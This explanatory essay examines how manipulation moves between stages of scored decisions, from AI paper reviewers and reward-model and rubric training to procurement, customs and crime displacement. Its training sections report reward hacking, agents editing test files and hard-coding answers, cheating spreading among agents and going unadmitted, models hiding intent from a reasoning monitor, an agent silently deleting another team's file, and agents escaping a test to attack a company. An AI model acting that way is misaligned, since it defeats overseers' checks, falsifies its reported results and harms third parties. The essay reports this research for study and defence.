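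Some of these gains may be deserved. A clearer abstract helps human readers too, and a better explanation of a paper's limitations makes the paper easier to judge. Wang and colleagues accept that one can't tell manipulation from better writing by a higher score alone. Human experts could say whether they also find the new version clearer, but asking them would use up the time AI reviewers are supposed to save.

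Bans on AI-written text wouldn't solve this either. Detectors are unreliable, and they may wrongly flag non-native English speakers more often. When a detector was run one way on 969 papers submitted to NeurIPS, it gave 28.2% the maximum AI score, while a more fine-grained analysis flagged only 12.7% with high confidence. Even a perfect detector would only show that an author had used AI, which many conferences allow. A panel of models may help less here than it does against hidden instructions. AI reviews resemble each other more than human reviews do, so the models may all favor the same kind of writing.

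Rewriting is therefore an obvious alternative for authors who can no longer get away with hidden instructions. Wang and colleagues found little direct evidence on how authors have responded to the new rules, so the number who have switched is unknown.

Conferences can reduce what authors gain by manipulating an AI reviewer. AAAI, another AI conference, gives every paper an AI review alongside the human ones, but the AI doesn't assign a score, so there is none to inflate. A flattering AI summary could still influence the people who decide.

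Reviewers can also check the code, logs and records of how the experiments ran. In one study that Wang and colleagues cite, giving auditors these materials raised their accuracy from 55% to 82%. Rewording an abstract doesn't change them. A dishonest author could still forge them, but doing so convincingly would probably take much longer than five minutes.

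## Reward models and rubrics in the training of AI systems

When developers train language models on automated scores, the models can learn tricks similar to an author's deliberate rewording of an abstract for an AI reviewer, even if no one is looking for them.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Developers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better, because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to every question. They use thousands of these choices to train a reward model to give the preferred answer the higher score. The reward model is usually a language model altered to produce a single number.

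Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give the standard formula linking scores to choices, known as the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B score a and b, the chance that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

This version leaves out a term for how inconsistent people are. If two options have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it a 95% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit people's actual choices as well as possible.

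The developer can then score any number of answers without asking anyone to judge them. The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-n sampling, keeping the highest-scoring of n answers, as firm B did with its thousand drafts in the roofing example. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the language model itself. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The developer repeats this many times.

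Suppose longer answers usually won the comparisons because they contained more information. The reward model can then predict people's choices fairly well by giving points for length, which does little harm while answers stay at ordinary lengths. But reinforcement learning reinforces whatever raises the score, and adding words is easier than adding information, so answers may keep growing long after the extra length has stopped helping the reader. This can happen even if the language model has no information about the reward model's existence.

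*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes trained models writing very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

### How much optimisation is too much

Gao and colleagues measured how far a developer can push a reward model's score before the answers get worse. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model instead and treated its "gold" score as the true quality. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these comparisons. They then optimised answers for a smaller model's score and checked how the gold score changed.

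To measure how much the optimisation had changed the answers, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the new system gives, one takes the natural logarithm of how many times more likely that answer is than it was under the original system. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. It is 0 if nothing has changed, and about 4.6 if the new system always gives an answer that the original gave one time in 100. For best-of-n sampling, it is

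KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward for best-of-n sampling was close to

d(α − βd)

α measures how quickly quality improves at first, and β measures how strongly the reward model's flaws reduce it. The table shows an invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.25. A quality of 0 is the original system's average.

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | True reward |
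|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The measured score rises with each row of the table. A developer who watched only that score would prefer selecting from 22,000 answers to selecting from 150, although the top-scoring answer of 22,000 would be no better on average than the top-scoring answer of 6. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed that it also predicted results up to 60,000.

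For reinforcement learning, the true reward was close to

d(α − β log d)

It peaks when log d = α/β − 1. The logarithm makes the decline more gradual, but reinforcement learning also moves much further from the original system for the same improvement, so d isn't a fair way to compare the two methods.

Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall in quality to answers unlike any in the original comparisons, such as extremely long ones, for which the patterns the reward model learned no longer hold. Random errors in the reward model wouldn't explain the fall if they were independent of quality and normally distributed, because a higher measured score would still mean a better answer on average, just by less than the score suggests.

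Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little better than chance. Penalising the language model for moving away from its original behaviour, another common safeguard, worked no better in these experiments than stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

A developer can also train a new reward model on new comparisons of the current model's answers. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k such rounds would add βd log k to the true reward. They didn't test this, and the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

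Additional data brings diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues find that the improvement a developer can achieve is roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons.

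Both studies treated a model's score as the true quality, so they can't detect cases in which people themselves choose the wrong answer. Gao and colleagues mention one such case, in which a robot hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

### Rubrics and automatic tests

Developers now often replace the single learned score with a more explicit list of criteria, called a rubric. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, describe how automatic checks worked well as rewards in mathematics and programming but left a gap in open-ended tasks, where software can't tell whether an answer is right. Rubrics help fill this gap. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains the common method, in which each question comes with a rubric, an LLM judge grades the answer on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.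 An answer that meets criteria worth 6 points out of 10 earns 0.6.

A rubric score of 0.6 is easier to explain than a reward model's score of 1.3, but a model can learn during training to exploit rubrics and tests too. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave AI agents programming problems that they could pass by hard-coding the expected answers or editing the test files. An LLM judge was highly effective at spotting the clear cases of cheating, and extra tests that the agents couldn't see added very little.

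MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that agents sometimes reason explicitly about fooling the grader, and sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat even while referring to them in their reasoning. In 2022, Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak for deliberate strategies and warned that their formulas might fail once models became capable of them.

### Planting a weakness to watch training find it

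In ordinary training, it is hard to tell whether a rising score reflects better answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem with CHERRL, a test environment in which they planted a weakness in the scoring. One LLM judge scored each answer against a rubric. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had an irrelevant feature: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a particular format. Training used the total, but the researchers recorded the two parts separately.

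A small model, Qwen3-4B, was trained on two kinds of task with one planted bonus at a time. In six of the eight runs, the total kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell. The last column below gives the trained model's result on a separate test of the same kind of task.

| Task | What earned the bonus | Step at which exploitation began | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | No bonus | – | 33.3 |
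| Following instructions | Particular words | 116 | 27.3 |
| Following instructions | Format | 301 | 27.3 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health questions | No bonus | – | 47.4 |
| Health questions | Blessings | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

Before training, the model scored 31.7 on instructions and 42.8 on health. All three planted bonuses for instructions left it below its starting score. Self-praise took the longest to appear on both tasks but did the most damage, so a long problem-free start to a training run isn't very reassuring.

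Exploitation tended to begin early when good answers already contained the feature, because training reinforced the feature along with the quality of the answers. Self-praise was at first more common in poor answers, so early improvement at the task worked against it.

The trick then spread more slowly when it was harder to perform. Exploitation of the format bonus spread slowly, and when asked directly, the model could produce the required format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. In the Kenyan experiment, people likewise changed behaviours that were easy to change more than those that were hard to change. Wang and colleagues suspect that in the two runs without exploitation, the feature was too rare for the model to discover it in time during training.

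An AI agent built to look for exploitation compared early and late answers in the training logs. It couldn't see the bonus, but it identified exploitation in all six runs and dated the start to within 16 steps in five of them. Simpler monitors, which judged each step separately, missed the exploitation in three of the six runs.

### What happens after a fix

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested stronger judges as a remedy for grading mistakes on medical and scientific questions. With weak judges, scores rose during training, but the gains didn't carry over when a panel of stronger models graded the same answers. Stronger judges greatly reduced this problem without eliminating it.

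The answers became more complete and met more of the criteria that asked for something to be present, but a panel of AI models that assessed them without the rubric still rated them less accurate, less concise, less relevant and worse overall. A rubric that mostly lists what to include gives a model little reason to leave out a false or useless sentence. Improving the evaluator therefore left the criteria as the main weakness. However, the panel may miss some of the same problems as the judges, and the study didn't isolate the cause of the decline.

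Some training methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly from people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods. Correcting for a known flaw, the bias towards longer answers, didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

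A model can also learn to exploit a monitor meant to catch its cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which a monitor detected cheating by reading a model's written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, strongly optimised agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intent. The monitor had been useful before then because training had not pushed the model to satisfy it.

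Telling models not to cheat can reduce cheating overall, even if some of it moves. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and varied how strongly the instructions forbade cheating. The cheating rate fell by about three-quarters, from 33.0% without a prohibition to 8.5% with the strictest one. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test system, and four models cheated more when told not to.

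Changing the test environment worked even better in a separate benchmark. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a required check or tampering with the function that measured success. Simple security measures cut the exploit rate by 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed just as many tasks. However, models with almost no exploits on the standard tasks had higher rates on harder versions. Their good behaviour may depend on whether they can find an honest solution, much as the student in Kleinberg and Raghavan's example studies only when studying is productive enough.

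Two proposed methods are meant to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so a model can't rely on a template written to satisfy the whole list. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives priority to criteria that can be verified and shows the judge only the material it needs for each one. Limiting what the judge sees should make it harder for persuasive writing in one part of an answer to influence the marks for another.

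### How often current models cheat

In July 2026, Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute had tested on cyber tasks cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. How often a model cheats is therefore more informative than whether it ever does.

The security company Gray Swan began publishing such rates in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a file another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The table combines rates from Gray Swan's page with others that Faisal reports.

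| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the best models are uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, so training models on scores doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating.

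Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, which makes the low rates more convincing. The company also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself. A low average still doesn't guarantee good behaviour on harder tasks, given Thaman's results.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Gray Swan reported how often a single model's agents cheat, but developers increasingly have many agents work together. Faisal describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

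In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, Vaid studied how cheating spreads. The agents wrote code for problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, and agents could report the fault instead. Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' submissions. The figures below come from several of the experiments.

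| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |

The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But other agents still learned from rejected cheats how to pass the test, and about a third of those agents then cheated. Keeping detected cheats out of the shared record would therefore work better than only labeling them.

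Some agents cheated without an example. Of 68 agents working alone that were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and weren't told this. False answers also became common in Colombia after officials learned how the score worked, though the officials had much more to gain than the agents.

Cheating could carry over to new work. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so replacing the agent removed most of the effect.

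Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Nobody marked any work as accepted. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

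The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, although it cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the task. The first cheat was planted in most of Vaid's experiments, so those experiments don't show how often one would appear in ordinary work.

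### Testing the rubric itself

Even with a better judge or a secure test environment, developers can still train a model towards the wrong thing if the rubric is poor. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, give the example of a customer asking about returning electronics to a shop that accepts them for 30 days. If the rubric specifies only a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer, a judge may give high marks to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day limit.

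One proposal is to test a rubric as one would test a measuring instrument. Each criterion should cover one thing and be concrete enough to apply. The scores should stay about the same when another judge uses the rubric, when the same judge uses it again, or when someone rewords it without changing its meaning. The rubric should also help a judge predict which answers people prefer, and it should be hard for an answer to score high while defeating the rubric's purpose.

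Roy and colleagues compared rubrics from six sources on four sets of human preferences, and no source did best on every test. Harmless rewording changed the scores considerably. Even for the most stable source, the average correlation between scores before and after rewording was only 0.70, where 1 would mean the answers stayed in the same order. The judge's own inconsistency may explain some of this. When it compared the same two answers again with the same rubric, it picked a different winner 13.9% of the time for the most consistent source, and more often for the others.

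Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, found that judges given a rubric tend to overlook qualities it doesn't mention. The judges also tend to give similar marks on every criterion, even when an answer is good in one respect and bad in another. For ordinary answers, adding a rubric changed six judges' accuracy by between −0.25 and +3.28 percentage points, so the average benefit was small.

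Someone who edits a rubric can change what a model learns without altering the judge or the answers. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that edits which passed benchmark checks could lower a judge's accuracy on other material by up to 27.9%. The remedies they tested helped only partly.

Roy and colleagues measured how easily a model could exploit a rubric by having an AI write answers that aimed for a high score on a criterion while violating its intent. A separate AI, which didn't see the scores, checked whether each high-scoring answer violated the intent. The researchers then revised the criteria, for example by stating what not to reward or by capping the score of answers with a serious fault. The share of attempts that succeeded fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, with almost no loss of agreement between judges.

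## How much of the manipulation moves, and how much stops

If a town makes its evaluator impossible to bribe, some of the people who would have bribed it give up, and others look for another way to win. The split depends mainly on how much they stand to gain and how much the next method costs.

### The next cheapest stage

Suppose 100 people could each gain from manipulating a scored decision, and their gains are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Bribing the evaluator costs 20, getting someone to tailor the criteria costs 35, and falsifying the inputs costs 50, counting money, effort and the risk of punishment. Each person manipulates the cheapest stage available, and only if their gain exceeds the cost.

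| Stages the town has protected | Cheapest stage left | Cost | People who manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Evaluator | 20 | 80 |
| Evaluator | Criteria | 35 | 65 |
| Evaluator and criteria | Inputs | 50 | 50 |

Making the evaluator incorruptible stops the 15 people whose gains lie between 20 and 35. The other 65 manipulate the criteria instead. Protecting the criteria as well stops another 15, and the remaining 50 falsify inputs. However good a defence is, it stops only the people whose gains would not cover the cost of manipulating the next cheapest stage.

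If the town had protected the criteria first, a study of that defence would have found no effect, because everyone was still bribing the evaluator. But protecting the evaluator afterwards would have stopped 30 people instead of 15.

The size of the gains matters too. An incorruptible evaluator would stop everyone if every gain lay between 20 and 35, and no one if every gain were above 35. People also differ in which stages they can reach. A bidder with no contact in the town hall can't have the criteria tailored, so its next option after bribing the evaluator is to falsify its own documents at a cost of 50.

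In *Anti-corruption in aid-funded procurement*, David-Barrett and Fazekas (2020) cite a Romanian example in which closer monitoring and tougher penalties reduced collective cheating in high-school exams. Richer students switched to paying bribes. Poorer students apparently couldn't afford to, and their grades fell.

### How automation can make the other stages cheaper

Suppose a tailored rule works only 70% of the time, rather than always as assumed so far, because human experts sometimes disagree about how to apply it. Someone who pays 35 for a 70% chance needs a prize worth more than 50. If nobody can bribe these experts, 50 of the 100 people will still manipulate. A formula can't be bribed either, but it applies the rule the same way every time, so the prize need only be worth more than 35, and 65 people will manipulate. This makes the formula more useful to someone who controls the criteria.

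There is some evidence that unpredictable scoring can hinder bid rigging. Ortner and colleagues found signs that subjective quality scores made cartels harder to run in Japan. But unpredictable scores also hurt honest bidders, who can't tell what the buyer wants.

Manipulation can also become cheaper when many decisions share one evaluator. Suppose manipulating the inputs costs 50, all of it spent finding out what the evaluator overrates. If one discovery works in ten tenders, the cost falls to 5 per tender. Manipulation is then worthwhile for 95 of the 100 people, more than when they could bribe the evaluator.

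Tricks for AI evaluators seem easy to share. Several papers in Lin's sample contained the same hidden prompt, and the text that Li and colleagues added to exam answers wasn't written for any particular question. Sharing a trick saves less work when each attempt needs something new, such as a forged certificate for every bid. A shared evaluator also lets its owner fix a weakness once for every decision.

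### Did manipulation move, or was it already there?

A study must document a change and a response that followed it to show that manipulation moved. Finding manipulation upstream shows only that it exists there. The table compares the evidence on this point.

| Case | Stage manipulated | By whom | What changed first | Evidence of movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese tenders | Criteria | Officials and firms | No change that would test this | None, though restrictive rules were common |
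| Czech and Hungarian contracts | Framing | Public buyers | A reform let buyers choose whom to invite below a threshold | Strong for contract values, weaker for corruption |
| Chilean purchases | Framing | Procurement officers | Audits | Strong for the procedure, weak for corruption |
| Albanian tenders | Not yet known | Not yet known | The AI evaluator isn't in use | None, only a forecast |
| Colombia's first poverty score | Framing, then inputs | Municipal officials, probably families too | Officials learned the formula | Strong |
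| Colombia's later poverty scores | Inputs | Families and perhaps local staff | The government dropped answers that were easy to falsify | Moderate, with no consistent measure |
| European bank loans | Inputs | Loan officers | The bank moved its cut-off | Strong |
| Web search | Inputs | Site owners | Search engines changed their criteria | Plausible, but without counts |
| AI reviewers of papers | Inputs | Authors | Conferences banned hidden instructions | Little so far |
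| AI agents under a monitor | Inputs | Agents in training | Developers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward | Strong, but from one experiment |

Chen found restrictive rules in Chinese tenders scored by randomly drawn experts. This fits the idea that officials turned to manipulating the criteria because the experts were hard to bribe, but officials may have written such rules just as often before the random draw began. Only comparable figures from that earlier period could show whether the rules became more common.

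Even the strong cases differ in what prompted the response. In Chile, auditors put one procedure under closer scrutiny and buyers moved to another, which is displacement in the strict sense. In Colombia, nobody had protected the timing of interviews, but officials switched to false answers because the formula made those answers more useful. The bank's officers used the same method on different customers. These cases support the model's assumption that people respond to incentives, but they don't all show what happens after someone protects a stage.

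Averaging such cases would also give an unreliable estimate of how much manipulation moves, because detected cases are a biased sample. The European bank happened to keep a record of every scoring trial, Colombia's false scores piled up at a visible cut-off, and investigators found Guangdong's rigged fertilizer tender while looking into something else. Careful manipulators and methods that leave no record are less likely to appear in any study. Researchers also tend to look where they already suspect a problem.

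### A reform with records from several stages

David-Barrett and Fazekas could follow manipulation through more of the process than most researchers could. They studied contracts from World Bank-financed projects in over 100 developing countries. In November 2003, the Bank began requiring electronic advertising of tenders and more oversight of buyers. The new rules applied only to new projects, so for years buyers awarded contracts under both sets of rules. The researchers matched 7,515 contracts under the new rules with similar ones under the old rules.

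| Share of contracts | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| With only one bidder | 22.4% | 18.7% |
| Awarded through a less competitive procedure | 7.3% | 9.6% |
| With only one bidder, among less competitive procedures | 67.3% | 81.0% |
| Signed within two weeks of the award | 25.0% | 29.4% |
| Won by a foreign firm | 15.8% | 13.7% |

Competition improved where the reform applied most directly. But buyers also used procedures that it barely affected more often, and those procedures became less competitive. David-Barrett and Fazekas treat a quick signature as a warning sign because it leaves little time to settle the terms. They had expected foreign firms, which usually have fewer local connections, to gain if the reform worked overall. They conclude that the reform may have had no net benefit.

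This may be too pessimistic. The overall share of contracts with one bidder includes the less competitive procedures, and it still fell by almost 4 percentage points, so on that measure the gains were larger than the losses. The other signs are harder to interpret, since a quick signature might just mean an efficient office. Bidder numbers were available for only 1,404 of the matched pairs.

The records stop when the parties sign the contract. If some buyers began to let favoured firms raise their prices afterwards, the study would have missed it. None of the indicators proves corruption, either, since a contract can have one bidder because only one firm wants the work.

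### What happens when police protect one place

Criminologists have much more evidence on displacement, because people have long suspected that policing one street just moves crime to the next. They also look for the opposite effect, called diffusion of benefits, in which crime falls in nearby places that nobody protected.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* summarises Guerette and Bowers's 2009 review of 102 evaluations of local crime prevention. Many of the evaluations tested for more than one kind of displacement.

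| What offenders might change | Tests | Displacement found | Benefits spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

These percentages count tests in which researchers found any displacement, so the 26% doesn't mean that a quarter of the crime moved. Guerette and Bowers could compare the amounts of crime in 13 of the evaluations. When crime moved to nearby places, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction in the protected place.

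Later reviews are at least as encouraging. Campbell Collaboration's *Hot spots policing is associated with reductions in crime* (2024) covers 78 tests of policing concentrated on small, high-crime areas, 27 of them randomised trials. It finds that benefits are more likely than crime to spread to neighbouring areas. *Problem-oriented policing for reducing crime and disorder* (Hinkle, Weisburd and colleagues, 2020) reaches the same conclusion about local programmes that address the causes of a recurring problem. Braga and Weisburd (2020) report that a committee of the US National Research Council agreed about hot spots policing.

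One reason is that many offenders take easy opportunities and won't work hard to replace them. A casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket because the local one has better security. After police cracked down on a street prostitution market in London, researchers learned that many of the women had given up the work, which they had done there only because it was easy money. Other offenders don't know where the protection ends, so they stay away from a wider area than the police cover.

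An example closer to false inputs comes from Sweden, where new identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud. Researchers checked some other crimes and found no sign that the fraudsters had moved to them.

### How far the crime findings carry over

The overall balance between displacement and spreading benefits depends on the tests that looked at changes of location. In the other 300 tests, researchers found displacement in 28% and spreading benefits in only 17%. This is less reassuring for scored decisions, where manipulation usually moves to a new method rather than a new location. Only 49 tests looked at changes of method, so the evidence is weakest for the most relevant kind of displacement.

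According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, offenders are more likely to move if they are highly motivated, know other ways to offend and have other opportunities nearby. An official who wants to steer a large contract often meets all three conditions, because the gain is large, the official knows the procedure well and the same office may handle the next stage. David-Barrett and Fazekas similarly expect corrupt buyers to try another part of the same process before entering an unfamiliar market.

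A student who pastes a sentence into an exam answer is more like the casual shoplifter, and so is a family that slightly misstates one answer in an interview, if the benefit is small. Displacement should therefore be greater in procurement than in these cases, but nobody seems to have measured both in a comparable way.

The best sign that much manipulation can stop rather than move comes from Kouremetis's tests, where AI agents cheated far less when the instructions forbade it. The mix of cheating methods changed in some models, which may mean they switched from searching for solutions to probing the test system. But the mix would also change if the prohibition reduced searching more than probing.

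Benefits could spread between public bodies if officials hear about checks elsewhere and become more careful. In Chile, 80% of procurement officers surveyed by Gerardino and colleagues said they learned about the auditing process from other public bodies. But they may have heard that audits find more faults in auctions, which would encourage unaudited bodies to avoid auctions too. Comparing bodies just above and just below the audit cut-off would then understate how much the audits changed behaviour.

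Transparency International ranked Chile the 20th least corrupt of 176 countries at the time, which suggests that a large shift between procedures can involve little corruption.

### When moved manipulation does more harm

Total harm depends on the methods manipulators use as well as on their number. In the cost model, an incorruptible evaluator reduces the number of manipulators from 80 to 65. If each bribe does 10 units of harm to the public and each tailored rule does 15, total harm rises from 800 to 975. A tailored rule may well do more harm than a bribe, since it can discourage honest firms from bidding at all, but a false certificate worth only a few points may do less.

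Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, explains how protecting one route can even increase the amount of cheating. Some methods are cheap to start but become costly when used heavily. Others are expensive to set up and cheap to use afterwards. In Yang's model, an importer who evades a share s of the duties D on its goods gains

Ds − θs² − F

where F is the cost of setting up the method and θ determines how quickly the other costs rise. The best share to evade is D/(2θ).

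Suppose the usual method has F = 0 and θ = 100, and an alternative has F = 20 and θ = 62.5. The government then doubles θ for the usual method.

| Importer | Before enforcement | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Small, with duties of 50 | Usual method, evades 25% | Usual method, evades 12.5% |
| Large, with duties of 100 | Usual method, evades 50% | Alternative method, evades 80% |

The small importer cheats half as much, because setting up the alternative method would cost more than it could recover. The large importer pays the set-up cost and then has good reason to use that method heavily, so total evasion rises from 62.5 to 86.25.

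Yang tested the theory on Philippine customs. Private inspectors checked the value of imports from nine countries and territories before the goods left, but shipments declared at under $5,000 were exempt. Importers avoided inspection by splitting shipments or declaring lower values, much as public buyers split contracts or lower their estimates. The government cut the limit to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 that November. Imports from everywhere else needed no inspection, so Yang used them for comparison.

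The share of affected imports arriving in shipments worth $500 to $2,500 rose after the first cut and fell after the second. Overall, the share in shipments worth $500 to $5,000 fell by 1.7 percentage points relative to the comparison group. The share going to export processing zones, where manufacturers could import materials duty-free and without inspection, rose by 2.7 points. The shift was larger for products with higher tariffs and import volumes, as one would expect if the set-up cost was worthwhile only for importers with a lot at stake.

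The estimate of the combined change was too uncertain to show that avoidance had increased, and Yang found no evidence that it had fallen. Yang estimates that the tighter limits cost the government a net $36.8 million over 15 months. Extra inspection fees made up $28.0 million of the gross cost. Duty revenue fell by about $11 million, because the losses through the zones were larger than the gains from small shipments. Some of the avoidance through the zones may have been legal, since a manufacturer could move into a zone and import its materials there without breaking any rule.

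Manipulation can also be harder to detect after it moves. A bribed evaluator has to give a score that another expert might question, but an honest evaluator applying a tailored rule can reach the same result with every calculation correct. The monitored AI agents kept cheating after training, but their written reasoning no longer revealed it. In both cases, someone who checked only the protected stage would see an improvement.

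An increase in detected manipulation at another stage can also be misleading. If auditors start examining tender criteria only after bribery becomes difficult, they may find tailored rules that officials had been writing all along.

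## Which defences hold when manipulation moves

A defence holds if it still lowers total manipulation after people have had time to adapt. Measuring only the protected stage can give the wrong answer. Chilean buyers, for example, escaped the auditors' longest checklist by holding fewer auctions. Measuring too early can also mislead, as in Guangdong, where fewer tenders failed Chen's test soon after an investigation but the improvement didn't last. The amount of harm matters too, because in the cost model a defence could cut the number of manipulators from 80 to 65 and still leave the public worse off.

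Defences also take honest people's time and money, and sometimes deny them a fair result. Researchers rarely measure all of this, so anyone judging a defence usually has to combine evidence about one stage with a guess about where manipulation would move next.

### Eligibility rules and criteria

Review by experts who don't know the bidders protects both the eligibility rules and the criteria. In Chen's simulation, such a review raised welfare by about 10%, but the simulated officials couldn't adapt to it. The review would also create work for honest buyers. Chen's experts highlighted a rule in 58 of the 151 tenders that had passed the statistical test, so more than a third of the apparently clean buyers would have had to revise their documents.

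An official who can't demand a pointless certificate might describe the job so that only one firm qualifies. The OECD (2025) guidelines on bid rigging advise buyers to state what a purchase must do and to avoid naming brands or methods. A town could ask for a roof that stays watertight for 30 years, and any firm able to build one could bid.

Publishing the criteria before anyone bids stops an official from rewriting them afterwards, but the official may already know what each firm will offer. The OECD therefore wants buyers to record what firms tell them during market research. A reviewer could then see that an odd requirement first appeared in a message from the eventual winner. An official can avoid leaving this record by talking to the firm privately, as the city leader in Guangdong did over dinner.

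Legal limits on weights do little to prevent manipulation in a close contest. If a law kept the price weight between 30% and 40%, an official could still choose the winner in the roofing example, because A wins at 30% and B wins at 40%. Setting one fixed weight for every school roof would take the choice of weight away from both corrupt and honest officials. In Chen's simulation, a 10-point increase in the price weight lowered the welfare from honest auctions by 3.9%.

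Manipulators easily got around China's three-bidder minimum. In the fertilizer tender, firm A met it by writing two extra bids. The OECD guidelines recommend flexibility about the number of bidders, along with a right to cancel a tender if the result isn't competitive.

### Complaints and public monitoring

Losing bidders know the market better than most auditors and have a reason to look for unfair rules. But they rarely complain. Chen found 1,192 complaints from 2014 to 2022 in a province with more than 300,000 recorded purchases. The authorities upheld about 29% of the complaints with usable data.

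| | Complaints before bidding | Complaints after the result | All scoring auctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 410 | 665 | – |
| Upheld | 26% | 31% | – |
| Average number of bidders | 4.8 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| Winner's average lead, in points | 17.2 | 7.9 | 18.6 |

Complaints after the result came mostly from firms that had nearly won. This is a serious gap in this defence, because the most thoroughly rigged tenders have no such firm. In the fertilizer tender, both losers were working for the winner, so neither was going to complain.

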